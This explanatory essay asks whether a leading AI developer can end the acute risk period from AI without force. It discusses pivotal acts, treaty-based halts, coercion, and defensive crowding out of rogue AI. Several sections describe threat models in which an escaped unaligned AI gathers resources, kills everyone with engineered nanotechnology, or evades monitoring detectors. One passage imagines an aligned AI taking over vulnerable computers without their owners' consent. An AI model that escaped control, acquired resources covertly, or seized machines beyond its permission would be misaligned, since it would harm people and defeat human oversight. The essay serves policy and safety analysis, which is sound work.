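# Can a Lead in AI End the Period of Acute Risk Without Force?

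## What an AI lead is, and what ending the acute risk would require

AI companies compete to build the most capable general-purpose models, and governments increasingly treat that competition as a contest between countries. An AI lead is an advantage in this race, measured by how many months a rival would need to reach the leader's current capabilities. Some developers and officials who fear the technology still want to be first, because they expect somebody to build dangerous AI systems sooner or later and believe a careful leader could protect the world from them. A lead held for that stated purpose is a protective lead. How much it can achieve without force depends on what kind of lead it is and what would have to happen for the danger to pass.

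### Measuring a lead

Researchers usually estimate leads from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into one index. On that index, the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

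The measured size of a lead depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A likely reason for the difference is that developers can train, on purpose or by accident, on questions that are already on the internet. Other comparisons don't give a duration. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A gap of that size might take a few weeks to close on a test where scores are rising fast, but most of a year on one where they have nearly stopped rising.

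Benchmark comparisons measure a lead in months by how long ago the leader had the capabilities its rival has today. For safety, the lead that matters is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current capabilities. The two figures are equal only if the rival moves at the pace the leader did. Comparisons of released models also understate the lead of a company that keeps its strongest model in-house.

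Theft can wipe out a lead of any length. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) points out that whoever steals the parameters of a system that is good at AI research may also gain the means to produce new research insights.

### Companies and countries

A company's lead over its competitors is different from a country's lead over another country, but people who argue about "the lead" often conflate the two. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States against a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek, one of the Chinese companies, before early 2025, when it caused American technology stocks to lose a trillion dollars in value.

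Estimates of the American lead vary even within a single autumn. In September, Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes the technology gap with the US*, quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". That was despite US-led restrictions on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Ten weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Ahmed's reasons included export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

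Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one company is a month ahead of a competitor in its own country, and both are six months ahead of anyone abroad. If only the leading company pauses for two months to test its model, it falls behind its competitor, but the country's lead is still six months. If both companies pause for two months, the country's lead shrinks from six months to four. So a company can have almost no time to pause without losing first place, even when its country has a comfortable lead. Using the country's lead to pause requires companies to act together, which will usually require a government. Similarly, a deal with one Chinese developer would not bind the dozens of others.

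### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI system that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Clymer, who writes advice for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, has in mind catastrophes on the scale of takeover, in which AI systems or the people controlling them disempower sovereign democratic governments. According to Clymer, either an irrecoverable catastrophe eventually happens or the world reaches a stable state in which such catastrophes are unlikely. Reaching that state is the "end of the acute risk period".

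The beginning of the acute risk period is harder to date. The closest marker Clymer gives is the "first dangerous AI", a system that would add a non-trivial risk of extreme catastrophe, say more than 0.3 percent, if its developer cared only about speed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, had already used the phrase in the strategy section of a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have had to come before. Before reaching that future, humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what it wants. Before that, the acute risk period would have to end, because people who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure will probably make catastrophic ones. Ending it would take some technology that reduces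 the risk, and MIRI expected the developers of an early artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) to use their system to create it.

The lead appears near the bottom of this chain, where the project that builds AGI needs one large enough "to afford to spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures". On this view, a lead gives the project time to make one system safe, but people must then use that system to end the danger. MIRI has since changed its priorities. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranked policy and communications above research, with an international agreement between major governments as one of the aims.

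Some writers use the phrase more broadly. The wiki entry *Acute Risk Period*, on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the whole time during which it is possible to destroy civilisation, by nuclear war as well as by AI, ending once humanity has spread across the stars. No lead in AI could by itself end the period in that sense. Whether a lead could end it is an open question only in the narrower sense, which is limited to AI.

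Clymer's word "stable" rules out many attractive plans, because postponing a catastrophe by two years does not end the period. In the discussion under Raymond Arnold's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), one commenter observed that many plans sound helpful but don't add up to an exit from the acute risk period, even when combined. Another replied that a delay is enough if somebody has a second plan that succeeds before the delay runs out. If a method for lasting safety takes six years to develop, a six-year delay is enough. A lead of a few months would need a second plan that works within those months.

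### Three ways the period can end

The danger exists only if somebody can build a catastrophic system, somebody does build it, and the system can do irreversible harm. There are therefore three ways to end the acute risk period, each of which permanently removes one of these conditions.

Prevention means that others cannot build such systems, because they lack the chips, the knowledge or the freedom to act. Restraint means that others could build them but don't, perhaps because they fear what they would create, prefer what they get in return for holding back, or trust an agreement that lets each side check on the other. Defence means that somebody does build such a system but it does no lasting damage, because society has repaired its software, prepared for engineered epidemics and used comparably strong AI for protection.

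Only prevention plainly needs force, because an actor with the money, chips and will to continue won't stop unless someone stops it. Softer measures exist, such as refusing to sell it chips, but a determined state can try to make its own, so refusal alone may only slow it down. If a country gives up its capacity willingly, for instance under a treaty, that counts as lasting restraint, not prevention. Restraint and defence don't require overriding a rival's will, at least in principle, so any case for a lead that never turns to force has to rest mainly on them.

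The routes can also be combined. A small group might lack the computing power to build anything catastrophic, while large companies hold back under an agreement and defences deal with any remaining threats. But together the routes have to cover everyone. An agreement that binds all the leading companies does little good if a developer outside it can reach the same capabilities a year later, before the defences are ready.

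### When a use of a lead is coercive

People disagree about where coercion starts on the range from friendly persuasion to bombing. The philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay. By his test, someone makes a threat if they propose to leave the target worse off than a baseline for not complying, and an offer if they propose to leave it better off than the baseline for complying. The baseline is the situation the target would normally be in.

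The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes Nozick's full account in six conditions. One party aims to keep another from doing something. It communicates a claim that it will attach a consequence to the act, one that makes doing it worse than not doing it. The other party finds the claim credible, refrains from the act, and does so partly to avoid the consequence. A government that tells a rival to halt a training run or lose the data centre therefore coerces the rival if the rival halts for that reason. If the rival continues, Nozick would call it only attempted coercion.

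Actual sabotage falls outside these conditions because it does not work through the target's choice. Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers such cases by distinguishing physical coercion, which works through force, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. A coercive use of a lead can be of either type. It means stopping rivals against their will by threats, sabotage, seizure or force.

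The possible uses of a lead form a rough scale. Most of the things Clymer lists that a developer might do about other people's AI fall in the upper half.

| Use of the lead | What the leader does | Who can do it | Does it coerce rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Makes society harder to damage, for example by repairing software | Companies and states | No |
| Sharing safety methods | Gives other developers techniques for building safer systems | Companies and states | No |
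| Offers | Trades money, access or other benefits for restraint | Companies and states | Usually not |
| Domestic regulation | Binds developers at home by law | States | Disputed for rivals at home; no for rivals abroad |
| Export controls | Withholds chips and chipmaking machines | States | Disputed |
| Sabotage | Secretly damages a rival's models or equipment | Mainly states | Yes |
| Armed force | Seizes or destroys a rival's facilities | States | Yes |

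Export controls are the hardest case, because the answer changes with the baseline. Nozick illustrated the general problem with a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

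Export controls leave a country that can no longer buy advanced chips abroad worse off than it was under past trade. Measured against a moral baseline, they leave it worse off only if it had a right to another country's best chips, which few exporters would grant. Nozick's rule favours the baseline of past trade, since the buyer presumably prefers it. Harry Frankfurt's reply to Nozick, set out in the university ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), counts against that baseline, because a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but has only made them a worse offer.

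Controls with no demand attached narrow what the target can do, but they are not a threat in Nozick's sense, because nothing the target does would lift them. Some philosophers would still call them coercive. Kiener cites Scott Anderson, for whom it is enough that one party uses a large difference in power to constrain another's possibilities for action. Refusing a sale looks closer to an ordinary refusal to trade than to sabotage, but predicting how a rival will react requires using the rival's own baseline.

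David Zimmerman argued that even an offer coerces when the person making it is also keeping the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while blocking the worker from looking elsewhere. The same complaint could be made against a leader that cuts off a rival's chips and then offers access to its own models in return for a halt in training.

Domestic regulation raises a different dispute, over whether legitimate pressure counts as coercion. On what philosophers call moralised views, only illegitimate pressure does, so a fair safety law coerces nobody. On non-moralised views, a police officer who orders a suspect to drop a gun coerces the suspect, even if the order is justified. Moralised views are awkward here because, if nobody has a right to build a machine that endangers everyone, a threat to bomb the data centre where it is being trained might not count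 as coercion. The non-moralised usage is better for asking what a lead can do without force, because it separates whether the leader stopped a rival against its will from whether the leader was right to do so.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

In the AI safety literature, a pivotal act is one actor's decisive action, usually with powerful AI, that prevents others from building catastrophic AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues that humanity's survival depends on one. Arnold insists on a narrow definition and objects to using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

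In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) calls it a "pivotal process" when many institutions reach the same result through separate steps. His example is an "immune system" for the internet, in which various states and companies each improve computer security and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running rogue AI.

The two differ in how many actors bring about the result, but that number doesn't determine whether any of them uses force. In a reply to Critch, Yudkowsky asked what sort of violence countries would face if they refused to let their computers be monitored.

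## The view that a lead only delays the danger unless rivals are stopped

Yudkowsky's question to Critch about violence comes from the view that a lead only delays catastrophe unless somebody stops the rivals. On this view, a developer that builds powerful AI first and makes it safe is no longer a source of danger itself, but everyone else can still build a catastrophic system a few months or years later.

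On this view, the danger remains even if the leader is well-meaning and has alignment methods (ways of making AI reliably pursue what people intend) that work, because an aligned system in one company's data centre does nothing about an unaligned one in someone else's.

### No weak act is enough

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave the argument its best-known form, in a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He begins by arguing that a very capable system would need very little to do so. In his usual illustration, the system gets internet access, emails DNA sequences to firms that turn them into proteins, and persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds even smaller machines, which spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky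 means this as a lower bound on what such a system could do, so doubts about nanotechnology in particular don't answer his argument.

If he is right, one dangerous system is enough to destroy the world, and nobody gets to learn from the first failure. A developer can't end the danger by building a system too weak to be dangerous, because others will later be able to build stronger systems and one of them will. So while only a few actors have AGI, one of them has to use it to do something big enough to stop the rest. His standard example is burning all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which companies train and run AI). He uses it as a slight overestimate of the power needed to keep half a dozen other projects from destroying the world six months later, not as a recommendation.

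Many alignment proposals fail when he applies that test. The system they would align either could not shut down all the GPUs or, if it could, would be very hard to align. To shut them down, the system would have to be able and permitted to build nanotechnology, which would make it roughly as dangerous as the systems it is supposed to prevent.

Yudkowsky denies that there is a smaller act, which he calls a "pivotal weak act", that offers a way out. The AI that performs it would have to be weak enough to be safe without a solution to alignment, yet the act would have to prevent anyone else from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people can't do already, since otherwise they could do it now without waiting for AI. He sees no reason for anything to meet all these conditions, and he expects the acts that would work to stay far outside what politicians are willing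 to discuss.

An AI that repairs software is fairly safe and useful, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model. An AI that writes a convincing report on the risks does something people can do themselves. An AI that finds and disables every unauthorised data centre would stop such training, but it would have to defeat the security services of several major states, and nobody should want to run such a system with unproven alignment methods.

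The failed search is some evidence that there is nothing to find, but it falls short of a proof because the search was only for a single act that would be enough by itself. Critch and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both think that many smaller steps could be enough together. To rule that out, Yudkowsky needs to explain why ordinary defences, built up over time by many people, would fail against a determined attacker.

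### Why the first strike might win

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre looks for that reason by asking when a pre-emptive strike would be necessary. Tyre assumes that several developers have systems of similar strength, and identifies three properties of the nanotechnology example that seem to make one necessary.

This view depends on attack being easier than defence. If defending were just as easy, building defences would make at least as much sense as striking first. The view also depends on intelligence mattering more than resources. Tyre imagines two AIs commanding fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one needs to compensate. If the answer is a huge number, facing a slightly smarter enemy is close to hopeless. If it is a handful, humans have a decent chance, because they start with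 nearly all the world's material resources.

The remaining property is that an attack costs little to prepare. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but only about nine countries have them, because uranium is scarce and turning it into a bomb is difficult and expensive. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal, the world would have little hope of limiting nuclear weapons.

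Tyre doesn't need all three to hold. A pre-emptive strike becomes necessary if somebody can cheaply or quietly develop at least one method of attack that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. One is enough because the attacker picks the method, while the defender has to be ready for every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. A favourable balance may not last either. Armoured knights dominated European battlefields until longbows and firearms arrived, and Tyre expects each new generation of AI, perhaps only months after the last, to change the available weapons again.

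If the properties don't hold, a large number of reasonably aligned AI systems could police the strongest one, provided that it isn't too far ahead of them and they don't conspire with it. Even so, Tyre thinks a hostile system might win slowly, by making money and gathering resources for years until it also had the material advantage.

Tyre takes up an awkward historical objection. By this reasoning, Russia should have crushed Ukraine, since it could choose any method of attack. German submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the First World War, yet Germany lost. Tyre suggests that most aggressors want to take something from their victims rather than annihilate them, and that people rarely remember lopsided conflicts because they end quickly or never start. Tyre is openly unsure about both answers.

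The Ukraine case also suggests a role for deterrence, which the three properties leave out. Russia has weapons that could destroy Ukraine and hasn't used them, presumably in part because its leaders fear what would follow. An unaligned AI that expects to win outright may have no such fear, but a rival government does. Tyre's argument is therefore stronger if a rival loses control of its system than if it keeps control.

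One reader of Tyre's essay suggested that a friendly AI might be able to wait until it can tell that another AI is hostile, then step in before that system has gathered the resources to do much harm. That would still take force, but against one AI system rather than everyone who might build a hostile one.

### What a lead is worth if the danger never falls

A small calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that nothing goes wrong while the leader is ahead. Once rivals catch up, the world faces a constant risk of irreversible catastrophe, with a hazard of h per year. If the lead lasts L years, the chance of surviving to year T is

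**exp(−h(T − L))**

where exp is the exponential function. Take a hazard of 0.10, which works out at slightly under a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and a period of 30 years. Without any lead the chance of survival is 5.0 percent. With a one-year lead it is 5.5 percent. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real hazard.

Under these assumptions, an extra year of lead always multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.1, a small gain when the chance starts at 5 percent. To have an even chance of surviving the 30 years, the leader would need to stay ahead for about 23 of them. If the lead ever ends, the chance of survival approaches zero over a long enough period. The view that a lead only delays the danger in effect assumes that h is constant.

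If the hazard instead falls continuously at 20 percent a year after the rivals catch up, survival with a one-year lead rises from 5.5 percent to about 61 percent. The lead doesn't cause this rise, because survival is also about 61 percent with no lead. A lead helps only if it causes the hazard to fall, or lets the hazard start falling before anyone else can do harm. The last column below shows the second possibility.

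| Length of the lead | 30-year survival if the hazard stays constant | If it starts falling only when rivals catch up | If it starts falling when the lead begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 61% | 61% |
| 1 year | 5.5% | 61% | 66% |
| 5 years | 8.2% | 61% | 83% |
| 10 years | 13.5% | 61% | 94% |

The chance of survival also depends on how fast the hazard falls. If it falls by only 5 percent a year after a one-year lead, the chance is about 22 percent.

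So the dispute is about whether a lead reduces the hazard, and by how much. Better defences, better safety practice and agreements between rivals could all reduce it, but dangerous AI may also get cheaper to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability drops threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 59,000, and a very large number of people could carry out a project that only a few companies can afford today. Assuming a constant hazard would then understate the risk during a lead, because the hazard would be rising.

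The atomic bomb is the usual historical comparison. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Winning Arms Races*, asks anyone who plans to win a race what they will do afterwards. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves this once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project. The United States got the bomb in 1945, which made other countries want one. It did not use its lead to stop the Soviet programme by force, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

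The lead did run out without ending the danger, which supports the view. But 77 years have passed since the Soviet test, and with a constant yearly hazard of 0.10, the chance of getting this far without a nuclear catastrophe would have been about one in 2,200. The actual hazard has almost certainly been much lower, even though several hostile states have had the weapons. Something other than force kept it down, probably the fear of retaliation and the cost of building a bomb. The argument for stopping rivals therefore holds only if AI is worse than nuclear weapons in at least one of these respects. The most plausible difference seems to be that AI is cheaper to build, which is why Tyre gives cost so much weight.

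### Force may only buy time as well

The formula also applies to a forcible act. Suppose the leader uses its one-year lead to destroy every AI chip in the world, its rivals need ten years to rebuild, and the hazard then returns to 0.10. The chance of surviving 30 years is about 15 percent, nearly three times the earlier figure. But the act only delays the danger, and somebody would have to use the delay to remove it for good.

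Time may also be short for reasons unrelated to rivals. Even if the United Nations authorised an AI to shut down every unauthorised AI project, and it succeeded completely and permanently, people would still have to decide what the next, far more powerful system should aim at. If pressure within the victorious coalition forced them to choose quickly, they might pick a goal with an unnoticed flaw. The result needn't look like a disaster. A system that put too much weight on reducing suffering might gently persuade people, over many generations, to live shorter lives and have fewer children until nobody was left.

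Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act also covers events that drastically raise the chance of a good outcome without guaranteeing it. This is hard to reconcile with the reply that an act which doesn't buy ample time is, by definition, not pivotal. One standard example of a pivotal act is an AI that copies fifty researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 27 years to work on alignment each day, though they might still fail.

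The reply wouldn't help much even if the narrow definition were correct. Every pivotal act would then buy enough time by definition, but a leader might not be able to perform any act that meets the definition. Yudkowsky's argument shows at most that something drastic is necessary, not that it would be enough.

### From a lone strike to a halt enforced by states

Yudkowsky's conditions for a weak act exclude anything people can already do, on the grounds that they could do it without waiting for AI. One such option is an international ban on building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every field). A ban needs governments that want it, but it doesn't need powerful AI, so nobody has to solve alignment first.

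MIRI's governance researchers have moved toward this view. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, and later use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present arrangement, with companies in charge. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers, one of which is "lock-in", where the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers.

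| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on their belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably escape human control. Someone more hopeful about alignment would give the national project a better score in the first column. The ratings in the war column depend much less on that belief.

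Of the scenarios, the national project relies most directly on a lead, and Barnett and Scher think it has to end in dominance. Its likely goal is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning military superiority so great that no other country can resist. They list seven ways it could fail, including that the lead turns out too small, terrorists get hold of the technology, a frightened rival starts a war, or the AI is misaligned. The plan could also fail even if the country wins the race and its AI is aligned. Superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence, in which case a nuclear-armed rival could refuse to stop. Or the measures needed to secure the world might be too invasive for any democracy to accept.

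Barnett and Scher do look for gentler ways to turn a lead into safety, such as demonstrating what the AI can do, making credible promises to share the benefits and not to attack, convincing rivals that misaligned AI is dangerous, and building very strong defences. They leave these as research questions, along with how the world would reach a state with no significant yearly risk of extinction. In terms of the calculation above, they are asking what would bring h close to zero. They think a project in a hurry would struggle to find out, because noticing and solving problems both require going slowly.

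MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the paper says more bluntly that even if the United States gained worldwide power by winning the race, it would lose that power to the advanced models.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty for the halt, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in as many other countries as they could. Its main limits would be on the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps computers perform.

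- The treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would be free.
- Further training of models that already exist would have a lower ceiling, at 10^23 operations.
- Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.
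- Research that makes general AI more capable, or that would make cheating easier, would be illegal.

The ban on research is a response to the threefold yearly drop in computing requirements. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be practical and consider it morally undesirable. They think the research ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

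The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of demonstrated success on alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. The halt is also a delay, but it would have to last until the researchers had finished their work, while a lead that rivals are closing might end before then.

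A lead plays a small part in this view, and the treaty would give up the American one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause that didn't bind anyone else would probably gain a couple of years. MIRI sees one possible use for a domestic pause, as leverage for a global one.

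The plan still allows for force, however. A country that refuses to sign faces export controls and sanctions, and if it seems to be working towards superintelligence anyway, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting its efforts. Much of the coercion would therefore come from a coalition of governments using ordinary means rather than from a single developer with a powerful AI. That is far less reckless, and nobody has to trust an unproven system with enormous power. But the plan would end the acute risk period peacefully only if no important country holds out.

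The treaty would also be hard to enforce. Because it lets existing chips survive, a country that broke it openly might reach superintelligence before the others could react. Inspectors could completely miss a project that used a new method needing far less computation. Leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might decide to abandon the treaty and race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge all these risks, and also that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

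### Using the lead against China

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has examined a more aggressive alternative. Its July 2026 *AI 2040* recommends an international deal, Plan A, and contrasts it with several other courses the United States could take. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes Plan B as fighting China with a US-led coalition.

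In the group's Plan B scenario, the American president announces that no rival will reach superintelligence first and merges the country's AI companies into one government project. The coalition launches cyberattacks on Chinese data centres and chip factories, then moves on to physical strikes. By 2031 China is still on course to reach superintelligence within the year. The president can go to war or accept a handoff, which means letting AI systems run further AI development and strategy. The group would advise the president to do neither and look for a better plan.

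A scenario can't prove what would happen, and its writers already preferred Plan A. Still, it is a useful test of the idea that a leader only has to be willing to use force. The leader in the scenario uses a lot of force and gets a delay that ends in a choice between two disasters. Sabotage also makes the alternative, a treaty, harder to reach, because the coalition has been attacking the factories of the country whose signature matters most.

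AI Futures Project expects that whoever wins the race will have only a small lead, leaving little room for caution, and will not slow down on its own to reduce the risk.

Some people who would much prefer a global pause also want a plan in case there isn't one. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends a fallback in which the leading safety-minded companies pause together for as long as their joint lead allows. They spend that time, or "burn the lead", on alignment research with very advanced AI, then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before their rivals finish. Alexander calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if nobody can stop the race.

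Even if the research succeeds, the new system arrives just ahead of the rival systems it is meant to guard against. It then has to persuade their developers to hold back, protect everyone from whatever they release, or stop them. Yudkowsky argues that only stopping them would work.

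## The view that a lead can become lasting safety by peaceful means

Some people accept much of Yudkowsky's account of the danger but don't think rivals should be stopped by force. They expect a careful developer to use its early access to powerful AI to make the world harder to destroy, so that by the time rivals catch up, carelessness elsewhere does less damage. In the earlier calculation, this means the hazard starts falling while the leader is still ahead. Critch, Christiano, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky and Clymer have described how this could happen, but they disagree about who would do the work and how much of a lead it would take.

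### A decisive result without a decisive act

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch examines an argument much like Yudkowsky's that he has heard from dozens of people. It holds that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one, so the first group should destroy the other projects' hardware. Critch accepts the premise if "the group allows" is changed to "the world allows". But then the conclusion no longer follows, because others besides the group with the AGI can act.

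Critch expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. On this account, a lead is useful mainly because it gives the company early evidence of what is coming and time to persuade governments, which have legal powers that the company lacks.

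Critch doesn't rule out force. He thinks humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing AGI unsafely. He objects to AI companies planning to do this themselves, because such plans would frighten rivals into racing harder and put the companies' own staff under pressure to act rashly.

Critch's "immune system" for the internet, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, spreads the work among states and companies. He argues that this is safer than a single act because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it doesn't repeatedly alarm people with a plan to do so. He admits that the coordination problems are very hard and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the finished system would be good enough.

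Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant having superhuman AI rewrite the internet's software until nobody could hack it, even through physical flaws in the chips. He also asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such proposals are.

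Some readers tried to work out what the monitoring would involve. One, who builds hardware and software systems, thought people exaggerate the power of hackers, and sketched a fairly robust detector. Many separate machines would inspect internet traffic and send alerts in a fixed format to an isolated supervisor, and people would review each alert before anyone acted on it. But the detector could fail without being hacked, because any margin of error would let some rogue AIs through. The same reader suspected that a pulse device is in practice a kind of missile, in which case a false alarm could mean firing one into China or Russia.

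Another reader pointed out that the detector would also have to be updated as AI advances, or it may miss newer systems. An attacker can then target the people who write the updates.

Yudkowsky is right that dividing up the work doesn't remove the use of force from this example. Even if each state installed the devices on its own territory, under its own laws, so that no country was coercing another, the plan would still have to deal with any country that refused. But Critch is right that it matters who can shut the data centres down. A government that shuts down a data centre under its own laws is much less alarming to its neighbours than a company with a plan to shut down everyone's, and a mistake in one country needn't spread to the rest.

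Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a different objection, that a cautious process may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but still make one more likely overall. He compared it to American regulators blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but led to much more from the lack of testing. Similarly, extra steps might slow down the most careful AGI project when it has the least time to spare. The same issue came up in the discussion under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. Critch argued that people who think only about the act ignore the damage done by intending it, and a critic replied that what matters is whether aiming for the act lowers the overall risk.

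Neither side has much evidence on that. Bensinger estimated that if the future is saved, there is a 2 to 5 percent chance that a pivotal process saves it. A commenter on the other side gave about the same odds for a planned pivotal act. The commenter thought that talk of pivotal acts makes people overlook smaller shifts, such as a process with an 80 percent chance of getting 20 percent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If that worked for ten years, each time on a fifth of the developers who were still careless, about 11 percent of developers would remain careless. Yudkowsky would say that 11 percent is more than enough to kill everyone. The process would suffice only if the rest of the world could cope with those developers.

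### How safe AI could crowd out dangerous AI

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided and argues that aligned AI systems can shorten the period of acute risk in three ways. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

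Christiano borrows the term "free energy" from physics, where it means energy available to do work, and uses it for opportunities that nobody has taken yet. An unaligned AI that escapes from its developer and starts with a small amount of stolen computing power must turn that into money, more computers or weapons to become a threat. It can do so quickly if it is the only system of its kind, because it can underbid human workers, break into computers that human defenders can't secure, and design weapons that no army can match.

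Now suppose aligned systems of similar ability are already in wide use. They do most of the jobs the escaped AI could have done, they have made computers hard to hack, and they have given armies and police forces better equipment. The escaped AI has to compete with these systems, which have far more resources, so it grows slowly, if at all. That gives people time to find it and shut it down.

Competition could greatly slow the AI's growth. Suppose the AI starts with 1,000 copies of itself, each copy costs $1,000 a month to run, and it spends everything it earns on running copies. If each copy earns $3,000 a month, the number of copies triples every month and reaches 729,000 after six months. If competition cuts each copy's earnings to $1,020 a month, there are only about 1,130 copies after six months.

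Crowding out works best against a system that has to grow before it can do serious harm. But the AI in Yudkowsky's illustration, which emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, needs hardly any money. Christiano thinks that story is unrealistic because somebody would have built less capable systems first. He expects that by the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have radically advanced human research and development. In the second case, defenders would have far better technology than they have today. This is reassuring only if the same advances don't help attackers even more, as Tyre worried they might.

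The mechanism can also be intrusive or look threatening. In Christiano's worst case for computer security, an aligned AI quickly takes over any vulnerable machine before a hostile AI can. That would protect everyone else, but it would happen without the owner's permission. Better military technology might stop a rogue AI but also make other governments think they were about to be attacked.

Christiano has doubts about demonstrating the danger, though it is on his list. He doubts that a strong consensus about catastrophic AI will form until such systems already pose a meaningful risk every year, and he thinks the world might respond unproductively even then. The response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence that humanity rises to new challenges. These doubts also weaken the case for Critch's plan, which depends on showing outsiders something that changes their minds.

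But Christiano only has to show that persuasion is more likely to work than force. In his view, an AI company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order. Existing states would correctly see that as a threat to their existence, and he believes Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. Getting governments to adopt the same restrictions through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival. He argues that preferring force requires extreme confidence about the details of politics, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to have that confidence.

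On this view, a six-month lead does nothing to reduce the opportunities that unaligned systems could later exploit if the leader keeps its model to itself. The leader has to use those six months to get aligned systems into wide use, so that they are already doing the jobs and securing the computers when comparable unaligned systems appear. A developer with a shorter lead and many customers might therefore protect more people than one with a longer lead and few customers.

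### Outgrowing the careless developers

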